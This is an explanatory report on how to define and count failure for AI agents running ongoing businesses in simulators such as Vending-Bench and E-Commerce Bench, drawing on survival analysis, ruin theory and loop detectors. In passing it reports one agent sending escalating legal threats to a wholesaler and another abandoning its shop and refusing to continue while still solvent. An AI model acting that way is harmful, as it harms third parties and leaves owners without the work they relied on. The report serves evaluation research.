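# Defining the failure event for AI agents in open-ended ongoing roles

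## What does failure mean for an agent whose job has no end?

An AI agent is a language model that acts repeatedly through tools such as email, ordering and payments. Most tests of agents set a task that has an end, such as fixing a software bug, and report the share of attempts that succeed. Researchers have also begun to give agents ongoing roles, such as keeping a shop in business, where the work is never finished. Measuring a failure rate in these roles therefore requires first deciding which occurrence counts as failure, called the failure event. The same record of an agent's work can yield a low or high failure rate depending on that choice.

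### Tasks that end and tasks that do not

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, divide tasks into episodic and continuing ones. An episodic task consists of separate attempts that each end in a terminal state. For example, a game of chess ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and the next starts afresh. A continuing task, such as controlling an industrial process, has no terminal state.

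The learner is supposed to collect as much reward as possible, but over an endless task the total can be infinite for both a good strategy and a mediocre one, so the total can't distinguish them. The usual solution is discounting, which multiplies a reward k steps in the future by γ^k, for some γ below 1. One point per step forever is then worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 points when γ is 0.99.

Discounting makes it possible to score an endless task, but it doesn't define when the agent has failed. In a standard example, a cart moves along a track to keep a hinged pole upright. The attempt fails when the pole tips past a set angle or the cart runs off the track. The designer chooses the angle, and a stricter one produces more failures from the same motion. Nobody has agreed on a comparable threshold for an agent that runs a shop.

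*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to language-model agents. It classes repairing software and operating a computer as episodic, because each attempt has a goal and ends when the agent reaches it. It classes running a business as continuing, and scores it by what the agent has accumulated. In its simulation, an agent starts with ¥100,000 and runs up to four online stores for 365 simulated days. The best of 18 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, ended with ¥1,431,425 on average. The researchers stop measuring on day 365, but a store can still have unsold stock and orders in transit that day, so there is no point at which the agent has finished the job.

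### A vending machine as the running example

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) introduced the simulation that started this line of work. The agent begins with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate one vending machine with twelve slots. It finds wholesalers through a search engine, orders from them by email and waits a few days for delivery. Another language model, GPT-4o, writes the wholesalers' replies. A second program, standing in for a human helper, follows the agent's instructions to fill the machine, collect the cash and set the prices. A formula calculates each day's sales from price, weekday, season, weather and variety of stock. Most tool calls move the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours. The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history, but it can keep notes in a scratchpad and two databases.

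A run is one continuous stretch of an agent doing a job, from its start until it ends or someone stops it. In Vending-Bench, a run lasts at most 2,000 messages and ends early if the agent goes bankrupt under a rule about unpaid fees. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. Their main score was net worth at the end of the run: cash in hand, cash still in the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price.

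| | Mean net worth | Net worth, worst run | Mean units sold | Units sold, worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 831 | 0 |
| Human (one run) | $844.05 | $844.05 | 344 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 | 375 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582.33 | $420.50 | 473 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 | 258 | 108 |

These results are out of date, since much stronger models have replaced all of the ones in the table. The human row is also based on only one person, who played for five hours. The experiment is a useful example because results varied so much between runs of the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more than the human on average but sold nothing in its worst run.

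Counting the small tasks within the role that do finish, such as an order placed or a shelf filled, is a poor measure of how well the agent does the role. In the table, GPT-4o mini sold more units than the human but ended with less money, because it set its prices too low. A failed small task is also weak evidence that the agent has failed in the role. In many of the runs that went wrong, the agent tried to stock goods on the morning of the expected delivery date, before they had arrived, and got an error message. A person would have waited a few hours. The lasting damage came from how the agents reacted to the error.

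So the failure event has to be something about the role as a whole. There are five main candidates:

- Bankruptcy: the business can no longer pay what it owes.
- An irrecoverable loop: the agent repeats a pattern of action, or of waiting, that it will never leave.
- Abandonment: the agent stops doing the job although the job is still there to be done.
- A false belief about the business: the agent acts on a wrong picture of its situation, for example of what is in stock.
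- Performance below a floor: output, profit or conduct drops under a stated minimum.

Candidate failure events can occur at very different points in a single run. In the shortest run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 18 simulated days, the agent wrongly believed early on that its orders had arrived. By message 190 it was searching for emergency contacts. It announced the closure of the business at message 245 and refused to go on at message 391, so abandonment came somewhere between those two messages, depending on how one reads the announcement. By its own tally soon after the refusal, the agent still had $476 of its $500, which would mean the business was still solvent.

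A run of Gemini 2.0 Flash shows the opposite risk, that of declaring failure too soon. At message 245 that agent, too, wrote that the business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it worked out from the date of an old email that its goods had been delivered, restocked the machine and made some sales. If the researchers had treated the declaration as a terminal event, meaning one after which a run counts as over even if the agent could still recover, they would not have seen the recovery.

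### Counting failures over time

Once someone has chosen an event, they can count it with long-established tools from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before something happens to them. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains these tools for cancer research, where the event may be death or the return of a tumour. The central quantity is the hazard, the rate at which the event occurs among those who have not yet had it or, for agents, among runs still going without it.

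Observation usually stops before some runs have failed, and these runs are called censored. A censored run shows that the agent lasted at least as long as it was observed, though its failure time is unknown. Evaluators can use that information by dividing the number of failures by exposure, the total time that all runs were observed without failing. Epidemiologists do the same with patients. Columbia University's *Incidence Rate* gives the formula as new cases divided by total person-time.

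Suppose an operator runs the same agent five times. The failure event occurs on day 40 of one run and day 60 of another. The other three runs reach their message cap without it, on days 100, 100 and 200. Total exposure is 40 + 60 + 100 + 100 + 200 = 500 days, so the estimated hazard is 2 ÷ 500 = 0.004 per day, or one failure per 250 days. Averaging only the two runs that failed would give 50 days, which is five times too short. If the hazard stays constant, the chance of lasting t days without failure is e^(−0.004t), or about 67% for 100 days and 23% for a year.

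The choice of event affects both the number of events in the numerator of this calculation and the days of exposure in the denominator. It affects exposure because a run stops adding days once its event occurs.

Evaluators also need to choose a unit of time. Backlund and Petersson capped their runs by messages, so the number of simulated days differed from model to model. The longest-lasting model, o3-mini, reached 222 days, and for stretches it did nothing except wait for the next day. An agent that idles uses few messages per day, so it accumulates many days of exposure and its hazard looks better per day than per message. Standard methods also assume, as Clark and colleagues stress, that censored subjects are as likely to have the event later as those who remain under observation. That assumption is not safe when the agent's own behaviour determines the day on which observation stops.

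### Why earlier survival studies could take the event for granted

Researchers have applied survival analysis to language models with some success. In each case, the test's design determined in advance what counted as failure.

The best-known work uses data from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's staff estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, then fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that length (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is one half.

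Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a simple model fits these data about as well as METR's curve. In this model, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Success therefore decays exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through one day's work has a 25% chance of getting through two days' work. The model also predicts that the horizon for 80% success is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Ord thought the most natural explanation was that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task.

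In February 2026, Ord stopped assuming a constant hazard. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* attributes the change to a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, who used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution: S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale and k the shape. A k of 1 gives a constant hazard, a k below 1 means the hazard falls as the task goes on, and a k above 1 means it rises. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. On this reading, an agent that has survived the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail.

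That reading is now in doubt. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of this type cannot establish a falling hazard, because it mixes tasks of unequal difficulty. Imagine that half the tasks carry a high constant hazard and half a low one. Among short tasks both kinds succeed fairly often. Among long tasks the hard kind almost always fails, so the successes that remain come from the easy kind, and these thin out slowly. The combined curve looks like a declining hazard although neither kind has one. (Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.)

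Running the same task several times can help to separate the two explanations. In Zhao's model, if the hazard is constant, two runs of a task of length t both succeed as often as one run of a task of length 2t. A falling hazard makes these two rates differ in one direction, and a rising hazard in the other. Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard for any model in METR's data. In METR's older data release, the comparison pointed to a rising hazard for five frontier models, but only under assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. In the newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

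For an ongoing role, the dispute matters less than what all sides in it share. Every METR task has a point at which a scorer can say whether the agent succeeded, and a length in human time that can be plotted on the horizontal axis. A shop has neither, but its first hundred days are the beginning of its first two hundred, so researchers can follow the same job over different lengths of time. METR's data never show the same task at two lengths, so reading these curves as an account of what happens within a task requires assuming that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task continued for another hour. For a shop, researchers can easily measure elapsed time, but they lack a definition of the failure event. Ord's chain of subtasks does not carry over either, since a shop can keep running after a botched order.

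Two other studies follow agents or conversations over time, which is closer to an ongoing role, but each relies on an event chosen to be unambiguous. In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) asked nine models factual questions, then tried to talk them out of correct answers with up to eight follow-ups, such as appeals to an expert or to emotion. The event was the first wrong answer, which was easy to identify because each question had a known answer. Conversations in which the model still held to the right answer after eight turns counted as censored. Across 36,951 turns, an abrupt change of subject between prompts was associated with a much higher hazard.

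Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, adapted the marshmallow test, a psychological experiment on delayed reward. At each of 20 steps, an agent could claim one point, which ended the episode, or wait, and an agent that waited to the end received two points. Of 84,540 trajectories, 14,025 (about one in six) ended in a claim, and the rest count as censored at step 20. The event here is an action that the software records and that ends the episode by rule, whereas an agent that runs a shop has no predefined action that marks failure.

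### What a usable definition needs

Without such a button, the definition has to specify what counts as failure, as the test design did in those studies. The event must therefore be one that an observer can see, can date, and has a reason to care about, and that two observers would agree had or hadn't happened.

Whether an observer can see the event depends partly on access. Anyone with the records can check a bank balance or a sales log, but a false belief shows only through what the agent writes and does. Dating the event is a separate difficulty, because an observer may see that a condition exists without knowing when it began. Clark and colleagues give the example of patients examined three months after surgery. If the tumour is back, the doctor knows only that it returned at some point in those three months. An owner who checks on the shop once a week has the same problem, and uncertainty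 about the date of failure makes the exposure uncertain too.

Clark and colleagues advise choosing an end-point that cannot be misclassified, which is why they prefer death from any cause to death from one particular cause. Similarly, a researcher can tell from the sales log alone that an agent's sales stopped, but has to make a judgement to say they stopped because the agent had given up. If a study needs such judgements, researchers can at least measure how far people agree on them. Bogdanov and colleagues had a language model sort the agents' stated reasons for claiming the reward into seven categories. Two of the researchers then checked 200 of the labels and reported a kappa of 0.83, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers could check judgements about a failure event in the same way.

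A definition of failure could pass all of these tests and still be useless. The agent's first misspelt email, for example, is visible, dated and beyond dispute, but it harms no one. Anyone studying failure in an ongoing role also has to specify whose loss they are measuring. The machine's owner cares about money, but a wholesaler who receives daily legal threats from the agent, as happened in one run of Claude 3.5 Haiku, has a complaint that may not show up in the accounts.

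The conditions also conflict. An empty bank account is easy to see, date and agree on, but it can come long after the agent has stopped doing anything useful. The mistaken belief that started the trouble comes much earlier, when someone could still step in, but it is far harder to identify.

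## When is a business run by an agent bankrupt?

Designers of simulated businesses usually program a run to stop when the agent goes bankrupt, but they define bankruptcy differently. Some stop the run as soon as the money is gone, and others give the agent a number of days to recover. They also differ on which account has to be empty.

### The rules in use

Three other simulators resemble Vending-Bench and E-Commerce Bench. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has the agent run the vending machine for a full year and adds suppliers who try to cheat it. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent in charge of a startup with $200,000, eight employees and a market of contracts to choose from. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent an online shop that buys each item from a supplier only after a customer has ordered it. The shop starts with RMB 2,000 in cash and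 a RMB 1,000 security deposit.

| Simulator | The agent is bankrupt when | Grace period | What else ends a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench, by Backlund and Petersson | it cannot pay the $2 daily fee | 10 consecutive days | 2,000 messages |
| Vending-Bench 2, by Andon Labs | it fails to pay the $2 daily fee | more than 10 consecutive days | one year |
| E-Commerce Bench, by Fan and colleagues | its bank balance is negative at the morning check | 10 consecutive days | 365 days, 4,000 turns, or three turns in a row without a tool call |
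| YC-Bench, by He and colleagues | its funds drop below zero | none | one year |
| MerchantBench, by Shi and colleagues | unpaid fines have used up its deposit | none, but the deposit acts as a cushion | 365 days |

In YC-Bench, a company pays its main running cost, payroll, on the first business day of each month. It can therefore be beyond saving for weeks before its balance drops below zero. One Grok 4.20 agent wrote in its notes that it had a month's money left. With six days' money left, it accepted a contract from a client whose contracts it had failed every time.

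MerchantBench has the most unusual rule. The shop closes only when unpaid platform fines, for late deliveries, returns and the like, have used up the deposit. An empty cash account does not end the run. All 48 model runs lasted the full 365 days. Fines alone are not a sign of failure, since the human participants paid RMB 5,622 in fines on average, more than the agents in any configuration, and still finished with by far the most money.

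Differences like these make survival figures hard to compare across simulators. *RetailBench* (2026) has agents run a supermarket for 180 days, and only a few of the seven models tested lasted to the end. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), most leading models struggled to run a startup for 500 days without going bankrupt. The rules, costs and time allowed all vary, so these results don't show whether a supermarket is harder for an agent to run than a vending machine.

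### Ruin with and without a grace period

Ruin theory, a branch of insurance mathematics, has names for both kinds of rule. Let U(t) be the balance at time t. Classical ruin happens at the first moment when U(t) is below zero. Parisian ruin happens at the first moment when U(t) has stayed below zero for a period d without a break. (The name comes from Parisian options, financial contracts that take effect or lapse once a price has stayed beyond a set level for long enough.)

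If T is the time of classical ruin, T_d the time of Parisian ruin, and d the grace period, then T_d ≥ T + d. A business can suffer classical ruin many times without ever reaching Parisian ruin. On the same set of balances, a rule with a grace period therefore records no more failures than a rule without one, and it dates them later.

YC-Bench uses classical ruin. E-Commerce Bench uses a daily version of Parisian ruin, in which the run ends once the bank balance has been negative on 10 mornings in a row. Vending-Bench uses a similar rule but counts unpaid fees instead of days below zero.

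A simple model shows how much the grace period can matter. Suppose a business starts with a reserve u and makes an average profit of μ a day, with random daily swings of standard deviation σ. If μ is positive and the business may trade forever, then:

- P(classical ruin) = e^(−2μu/σ²)
- P(Parisian ruin) = e^(−2μu/σ²) × [φ(m) − mΦ(−m)] / [φ(m) + mΦ(m)], where m = μ√d/σ

φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The exponential is the chance that the balance ever falls to zero. The fraction is the chance that, starting from zero, the balance will at some point stay negative for d days in a row.

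A shop with $100 in reserve, whose daily profit averages $10 with swings of $50, has a 45% chance of ruin with no grace period, 9% with a grace period of ten days and about 0.3% with one of 90 days.

If the average profit is zero or negative, both probabilities are 1, and a longer grace period only delays bankruptcy. This is the best argument for a grace period, since it spares businesses that are temporarily short of cash but still catches those that steadily lose money. The model assumes that the agent trades as before while overdrawn, so an agent that cannot buy stock without cash will recover less often than the formula predicts.

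Bank regulators face a similar choice when they define default. Under the Basel framework, the international standard for bank regulation, a borrower is in default when more than 90 days behind on a material debt. The borrower is also in default, even before then, if the bank thinks full repayment is unlikely unless it takes a step such as selling the collateral. This second test requires judgement, which the simulators avoid. The Basel definition also ignores trivial sums, whereas E-Commerce Bench treats an overdraft of one yuan the same as one of ten thousand. Default need not be final, since a borrower who no longer meets either condition can return to normal status.

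### Out of cash or worth nothing?

Insolvency law distinguishes a business that cannot pay its bills as they fall due from one that owes more than it owns. E-Commerce Bench can show one condition occurring without the other because Fan and colleagues divided the agent's money among three accounts.

The agent pays every cost immediately from its bank account. When it ships an order, the customer's payment, less a 2% commission, goes into escrow for nine days and then into a wallet on the sales platform. The agent can spend that money only after moving it to the bank, which takes ten simulated minutes and costs nothing. In one example, 40 units of an accessory cost ¥2,447 on the day of the order and brought in their first cash on day 16. That delay is longer than the ten-day grace period, so an agent that puts nearly all its cash into good stock can go bankrupt before that stock brings in any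 money.

Across 90 runs, Fan and colleagues recorded 177 mornings on which the bank account was overdrawn. On 66 of them (37%), the wallet already held enough to cover the shortfall, and the agent was short of cash only because it had not made a withdrawal. The 37% may reflect the habits of a few agents, because the 177 mornings are not independent. Gemini 3.1 Pro's five runs account for 73 of them, and the spread between those runs implies that about 60 came from a single run.

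Because the bankruptcy rule counts only consecutive overdrawn days, one Claude Opus 4.6 run survived despite having fifteen overdrawn mornings scattered over the year. The model's averages imply that its two bankrupt runs had only ten each, including the last. A rule based on total overdrawn days would have ranked the surviving run as the worst of the three.

Two GPT-5.5 runs went bankrupt on day 17, so their accounts were first overdrawn on day 8. In one run, the bank balance no longer covered a day's operating costs of ¥460 by the afternoon of 3 January. Neither agent had sold anything. No run of any model had money in the wallet before day 15, so these agents had spent their reserve before revenue could have arrived.

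The agents' instructions state the bankruptcy rule, and a reminder repeats it whenever the bank balance is too low for the day's operating costs. But no tool counts overdrawn mornings, so an agent has to keep count itself. Agents can also get the rule wrong. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent that closed its vending business after 18 days believed it would fail after ten days without sales, when the real condition was ten days of unpaid fees.

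Whether a business is worth nothing depends partly on how its unsold goods are valued. Backlund and Petersson count them at the wholesale price. Fan and colleagues leave them out of total assets, although an agent that closes a store can sell its stock for 10% of what the stock cost. Andon Labs scores only the bank balance.

Whether a business counts as bankrupt can depend on whether the test is cash or net worth. Backlund and Petersson write that every model had runs that went bankrupt, yet the lowest final net worth in any of their main runs was $157.25. Either they use the word loosely or those agents ran out of cash while they still owned goods. The second can happen. One Claude 3.5 Haiku agent paid $272.50 for products, failed to notice that they had arrived, and let the daily fee drain its account while the products sat in storage.

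### One bankruptcy, day by day

Fan and colleagues trace one bankruptcy in detail, from a run of Qwen3.5-Plus. The figures below are in yuan. Total assets are the sum of the three accounts and exclude stock.

| Morning of | Bank | Total assets | Units in warehouse | Daily storage fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 January | 65,101 | 65,101 | 0 | 0 |
| 22 January | 29,070 | 38,429 | 1,028 | 74 |
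| 1 April | 18,892 | 19,198 | 1,637 | 251 |
| 1 May | 15 | 216 | 1,570 | 426 |
| 2 May | −772 | −571 | 1,568 | 426 |
| 9 May | −6,286 | −4,111 | 1,528 | 428 |
| 11 May | −3,968 | −1,346 | 291 | 57 |

The agent opened four stores on the first day and soon spent about three fifths of its money on inventory. It then sold only 1,428 units in 130 days. Half of its 24 purchase orders went to fraudulent suppliers, which made the losses worse.

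Storage fees caused the rest of the losses. The fee per unit rises with the age of the goods and nearly doubles after 90 days in the warehouse, which stock bought in January reaches in April. Between 1 April and 1 May the number of units fell slightly, but the daily fee rose by 70%. The bank balance fell by about ¥630 a day that month, compared with about ¥150 a day between 22 January and 1 April.

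The business was first overdrawn on the morning of 2 May, and its total assets turned negative that day. One day before the grace period ran out, the agent liquidated three of its stores but recovered too little. The run ended on 11 May, the tenth overdrawn morning. The wallet had never held more than ¥1,598 before then, so a withdrawal could not have saved the business.

The choice between classical and Parisian ruin makes little difference for this run, because the two dates are nine days apart after four months of trading. Both dates are too late for a rescue, since the agent made the decisive purchases in January and anyone trying to save the business would have needed a warning by early April at the latest.

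### How much depends on the environment

Backlund and Petersson varied the conditions of Vending-Bench using GPT-4o mini, with five runs per setting. With a starting balance of $100 instead of $500, the agent sold far fewer units because it had less time to find a supplier before the daily fee used up its cash. With $2,500 it sold slightly more, but the results varied too much for a firm conclusion. When the fee was $5 a day, every run ended before day 100. With no fee, sales did not improve, and the agent tended to get stuck waiting for the next day.

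These results are in units sold, so they do not give a bankruptcy rate for each setting. The table shows how long an agent would last if it did nothing except let the days pass, which gives a rough idea of how the settings affect bankruptcy. It covers Vending-Bench's settings and two other simulators.

| Setting | Starting money | Cost of doing nothing | An idle agent goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
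| Vending-Bench, standard | $500 | $2 a day | on day 260 |
| Vending-Bench, low balance | $100 | $2 a day | on day 60 |
| Vending-Bench, high balance | $2,500 | $2 a day | on day 1,260 |
| Vending-Bench, high fee | $500 | $5 a day | on day 110 |
| Vending-Bench, no fee | $500 | nothing | never |
| YC-Bench | $200,000 | about $47,000 a month | at the fifth payroll |
| E-Commerce Bench, no store open | ¥100,000 | ¥1,000 a day after the first week | on about day 117 |
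| E-Commerce Bench, one cheap store open | ¥100,000 | ¥60 a day, after ¥500 to open | after four and a half years |

The YC-Bench figure assumes that salaries start in the middle of the ranges that He and colleagues give. In MerchantBench, fines arise only from orders, so an agent that offers nothing for sale can't use up its deposit.

These dates assume that the agent keeps advancing to the next day. Doing so takes few messages, so in the standard version of Vending-Bench such an agent would reach day 260 well before the 2,000-message limit. An agent that stops calling tools can avoid bankruptcy, because the simulated clock advances toward the next fee only when the agent calls a tool. In its worst run, o3-mini wrote its tool calls in the wrong format for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended with a net worth of $369.05.

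The last two rows of the table show the effect within one simulator. An agent that opens a single cheap store in E-Commerce Bench and then does nothing would finish the year with about ¥77,600. It would stay solvent throughout and beat the average result of three of the 18 models.

A bankruptcy rate thus depends on both the agent and the costs the designer sets. Researchers can still use it to compare two agents in the same environment, but it is weak evidence of how either would fare in a real shop unless the ratio of reserves to running costs is similar there.

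### What bankruptcy catches and what it misses

Bankruptcy is easy to see, date and agree on, and it marks a loss that an owner would care about. In E-Commerce Bench, five models lost more than half of their peak assets in an average run, and they include all four models that ever went bankrupt. This overlap is partly automatic, because a bankrupt run has by definition lost nearly all its money, which raises its model's average loss.

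Bankruptcy is less useful for deciding which agent an owner should prefer. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt in two of its five runs, but its final assets averaged ¥702,000 across all five, the third highest of the 18 models. Kimi K2.6 was never overdrawn but lost 30% of its starting money on average, finishing with ¥70,000. An owner who can afford several shops might choose GPT-5.5, while an owner with only one might not. Fan and colleagues also found that the two highest earners kept the thinnest cash reserves of all the models that never went bankrupt, so a low bankruptcy rate can reflect caution as much as skill.

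Averages can hide bankruptcies. In YC-Bench, two of Claude Sonnet 4.6's three runs went bankrupt, but it finished with $103,000 on average, about half its starting capital. The third run must therefore have ended with more than $300,000.

The most serious objection is that an agent can stop working while it still has money. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent gave up with $476, enough to pay the $2 daily fee for another 238 days. This delay before bankruptcy grows as agents improve and build up larger balances. GPT-6 Astra leads Vending-Bench 2 with an average final balance of $15,515. If it stopped working with that balance and the fee stayed at $2 a day, it would take more than 21 years to go bankrupt.

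## How can anyone tell that a loop is irrecoverable?

Agents that stop working while they still have money have often fallen into a loop, repeating a pattern of behaviour without making progress. An observer can usually spot the pattern within a few messages, but it is much harder to tell whether the agent would ever have left it, because the log ends when observation stops.

### Kinds of loop

Loops differ in what the agent repeats:

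- Exact repetition: the agent makes the same tool call with the same inputs and gets the same result. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, describe an agent that was counting groups of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same coordinates each time, because it had not marked that server as visited.
- Alternation: the agent moves back and forth between a few actions. Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, had models travel from one Wikipedia page to another by following links, in at most 30 steps. In one game, Gemini 3 went back and forth between the pages for Bawal and Rewari from step 8 to step 30, with only a few detours.
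- Escalation on a single theme: the agent pursues one idea with growing intensity. The Claude 3.5 Haiku agent's early legal threats to its supplier gave 30 days' notice, and the later ones gave one second.

Researchers disagree about how much repetition makes a loop. Ziomek and colleagues count a loop in any game where the agent visits a page twice. Chen and colleagues count one in any run where even one repeated call returns the same result. *TIDE* (2026) calls a single return to an earlier state a cycle, and reserves "loop" for a cycle that the agent immediately repeats. An agent that goes from page A to page B, back to A and then to C has looped by Ziomek and colleagues' definition, but not by *TIDE*'s.

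Escalation is the hardest kind of loop to define because the agent never sends the same email twice. An observer could instead check whether the business has changed, comparing only selected facts because the date and bank balance change every day. *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in text-based games, where the step count rises even during a loop. It compares facts such as the agent's location and what it is carrying. For a vending business, an observer could compare the stock, the contents of the machine and the open orders. All three stayed the same while the Haiku agent kept sending different emails.

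### What would make a loop permanent

An absorbing state is one that an agent can enter but never leave. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a study of robots that learn without being reset, defines it as a state from which no sequence of permitted actions leads back to the starting conditions. For example, an object may have fallen to the floor beyond the robot's reach. At a constant risk of 1% a week, an agent has only a 59% chance of avoiding such a state for a year. Regular resets limit this risk in a laboratory, but an agent in an ongoing role does not get them.

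The loops in Vending-Bench are not absorbing in this sense, because the agent could always have left them. The same is true of loops in the Wikipedia game, where Ziomek and colleagues kept only pages that can all be reached from one another. An agent that circles until step 30 does so through its own choices. Calling such a loop irrecoverable is therefore a prediction about how the agent would have behaved later.

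A finite log could prove that a loop is irrecoverable if the agent and its environment were both deterministic. Once everything that affects their next step had repeated exactly, every later step would have to repeat too. But a language model's output is usually partly random, so there is normally some chance, perhaps a tiny one, that the next message breaks the pattern.

### Two runs and three cut-offs

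Proof is rarely available, so a researcher might declare a loop irrecoverable once it has lasted a set number of messages. Two Vending-Bench runs show the difficulty with this rule.

In o3-mini's worst run, the agent spent about the last 1,300 messages typing its tool calls as ordinary text. It would announce that it was advancing to the next day, receive the standard reminder to continue its mission by using its tools, and make the announcement again.

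The Gemini 2.0 Flash agent gave up at message 245 and later recovered. At message 970, it was begging for something to do and offering to search for cat videos. Later it began writing about its own despair in the third person. It was still doing this when it noticed the date on the delivery email at message 1,081, which was 836 messages after it gave up.

| Cut-off | o3-mini, stuck from about message 700 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, stuck from message 245 |
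|---|---|---|
| 100 messages | irrecoverable at about message 800 | irrecoverable at message 345, which is wrong |
| 500 messages | irrecoverable at about message 1,200 | irrecoverable at message 745, which is wrong |
| 1,000 messages | irrecoverable at about message 1,700 | still recoverable, which is right |

Any cut-off between about 840 and 1,300 messages separates the two runs, but only someone who already knew how the runs ended could have chosen one.

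Even the o3-mini verdict is unproven. The agent wrote every second message, so it failed about 650 times in a row. Suppose that each attempt had the same small chance of using the correct format. If that chance was 0.46%, a streak of 650 failures would still occur 5% of the time. An agent with that chance would also have had a 95% probability of recovering within the next 650 attempts. By the usual statistical standard, then, the log does not rule out an agent that would very probably have recovered had the run gone on for another 1,300 messages. (The chance may well have fallen as the history filled up with failed attempts, but the log can't establish that either.)

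Long cut-offs have a drawback too, because they can miss loops that start late. In a run capped at 2,000 messages, a cut-off of 1,000 can never identify a loop that starts in the second half.

### How often agents leave loops

Many agents that loop go on to succeed. Chen and colleagues tested six models on programming puzzles solved through tool calls, with software that summarised older history to save space. On average, runs with at least one exact repeat failed 59.5% of the time, so about two in five succeeded. Runs without a repeat failed 33.4% of the time.

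Loops may also be more a symptom of trouble than its cause. When Chen and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B to avoid repeats, the share of runs with a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but the success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. The success rates of two larger models, however, rose by about seven percentage points.

Ziomek and colleagues measured recovery as the share of looping games that the agent still won. Gemini 3 Pro recovered in 62% of its looping games when the target was three or four links away, but in only 10% when it was seven or eight links away. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best rate on those harder games, at 12%. A model's recovery rate can vary this much with the task, so a rate measured in one environment is weak evidence of its rate in another.

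These rates also depend on the 30-step limit. In one game, Gemini 3 chose the link from "Parthenon" to "Athens" at steps 9 and 15. It did not detect the loop until step 26, then tried "Ephesus" and won. With a 25-step limit, this game would have counted as a loop without recovery.

An agent's own account is not a reliable way to tell whether a loop is irrecoverable. In a sample of games that Ziomek and colleagues read closely, the models nearly always acknowledged that they were revisiting pages, but often kept doing it.

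### Stuck detectors in agent software

Developers can't wait indefinitely to see whether a loop is permanent, because every repeated call costs money. The simplest safeguard is a limit on the number of turns. According to *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), widely used frameworks such as LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK offer one. But a turn limit can't distinguish a loop from a long stretch of good work, and an agent in an ongoing role will eventually reach any limit. A run that ends at the limit should count as censored unless there is separate evidence of failure.

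Some frameworks also have rules for detecting repetition. The table compares four sets of rules: the *agent stuck detector* in OpenHands, an open-source framework for software agents; those in the toolkit of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models; Vstorm's *Stuck Loop Detection*; and those in the coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026).

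| Detector | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | same action and same result, 4 times; same action and an error, 3 times; 3 messages in a row without user input or progress; two action-result pairs alternating for 6 cycles; repeated errors from an overfull context window | the software can halt the agent |
| OpenRouter | the same call with the same inputs, turn after turn | it notes the 2nd call, blocks at the 3rd and stops the run at the 6th |
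| Vstorm | the same call with the same inputs, 3 times in a row | the software intervenes |
| Terminal coding agent | the same call with the same inputs, within 3 repetitions among the last 20 calls | a warning, then a pause in which the user decides |

These thresholds are far below the 836 messages that Gemini 2.0 Flash needed. Low thresholds are reasonable for an alarm meant to save money, but it shows only that the agent is repeating itself now.

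The detectors would also miss some of the loops in Vending-Bench. OpenHands' rule about three messages in a row would miss o3-mini's loop, though it seems to fit, because the detector examines only what has happened since the last user message. Vending-Bench's reminders arrive as user messages, so each one would have reset the count. An earlier version of the detector had a setting for automated runs that considered the whole history. Rules about identical calls would also miss Haiku's threats, because each email was different.

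False alarms are also likely. An agent that sensibly waits three days for a delivery makes three identical calls, which is enough to trigger Vstorm's rule. OpenHands also compares the results, so a new date or sales report each morning would prevent the alarm. To allow for legitimate repetition, *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) first uses a simple rule to flag possible loops, including cycles of two to four actions, and then has the model judge whether it is really stuck.

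### The Meltdown Onset Point

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, take a different approach and look for disorder. Their Meltdown Onset Point is meant to mark the step at which an agent passes from coherent work, even if mistaken, to incoherent behaviour such as looping or inventing tool results. They calculate it as follows:

1. Take the last five tool calls and find the share pᵢ that went to each tool.
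2. Compute the entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is zero if the agent used a single tool and rises as its calls spread over more tools.
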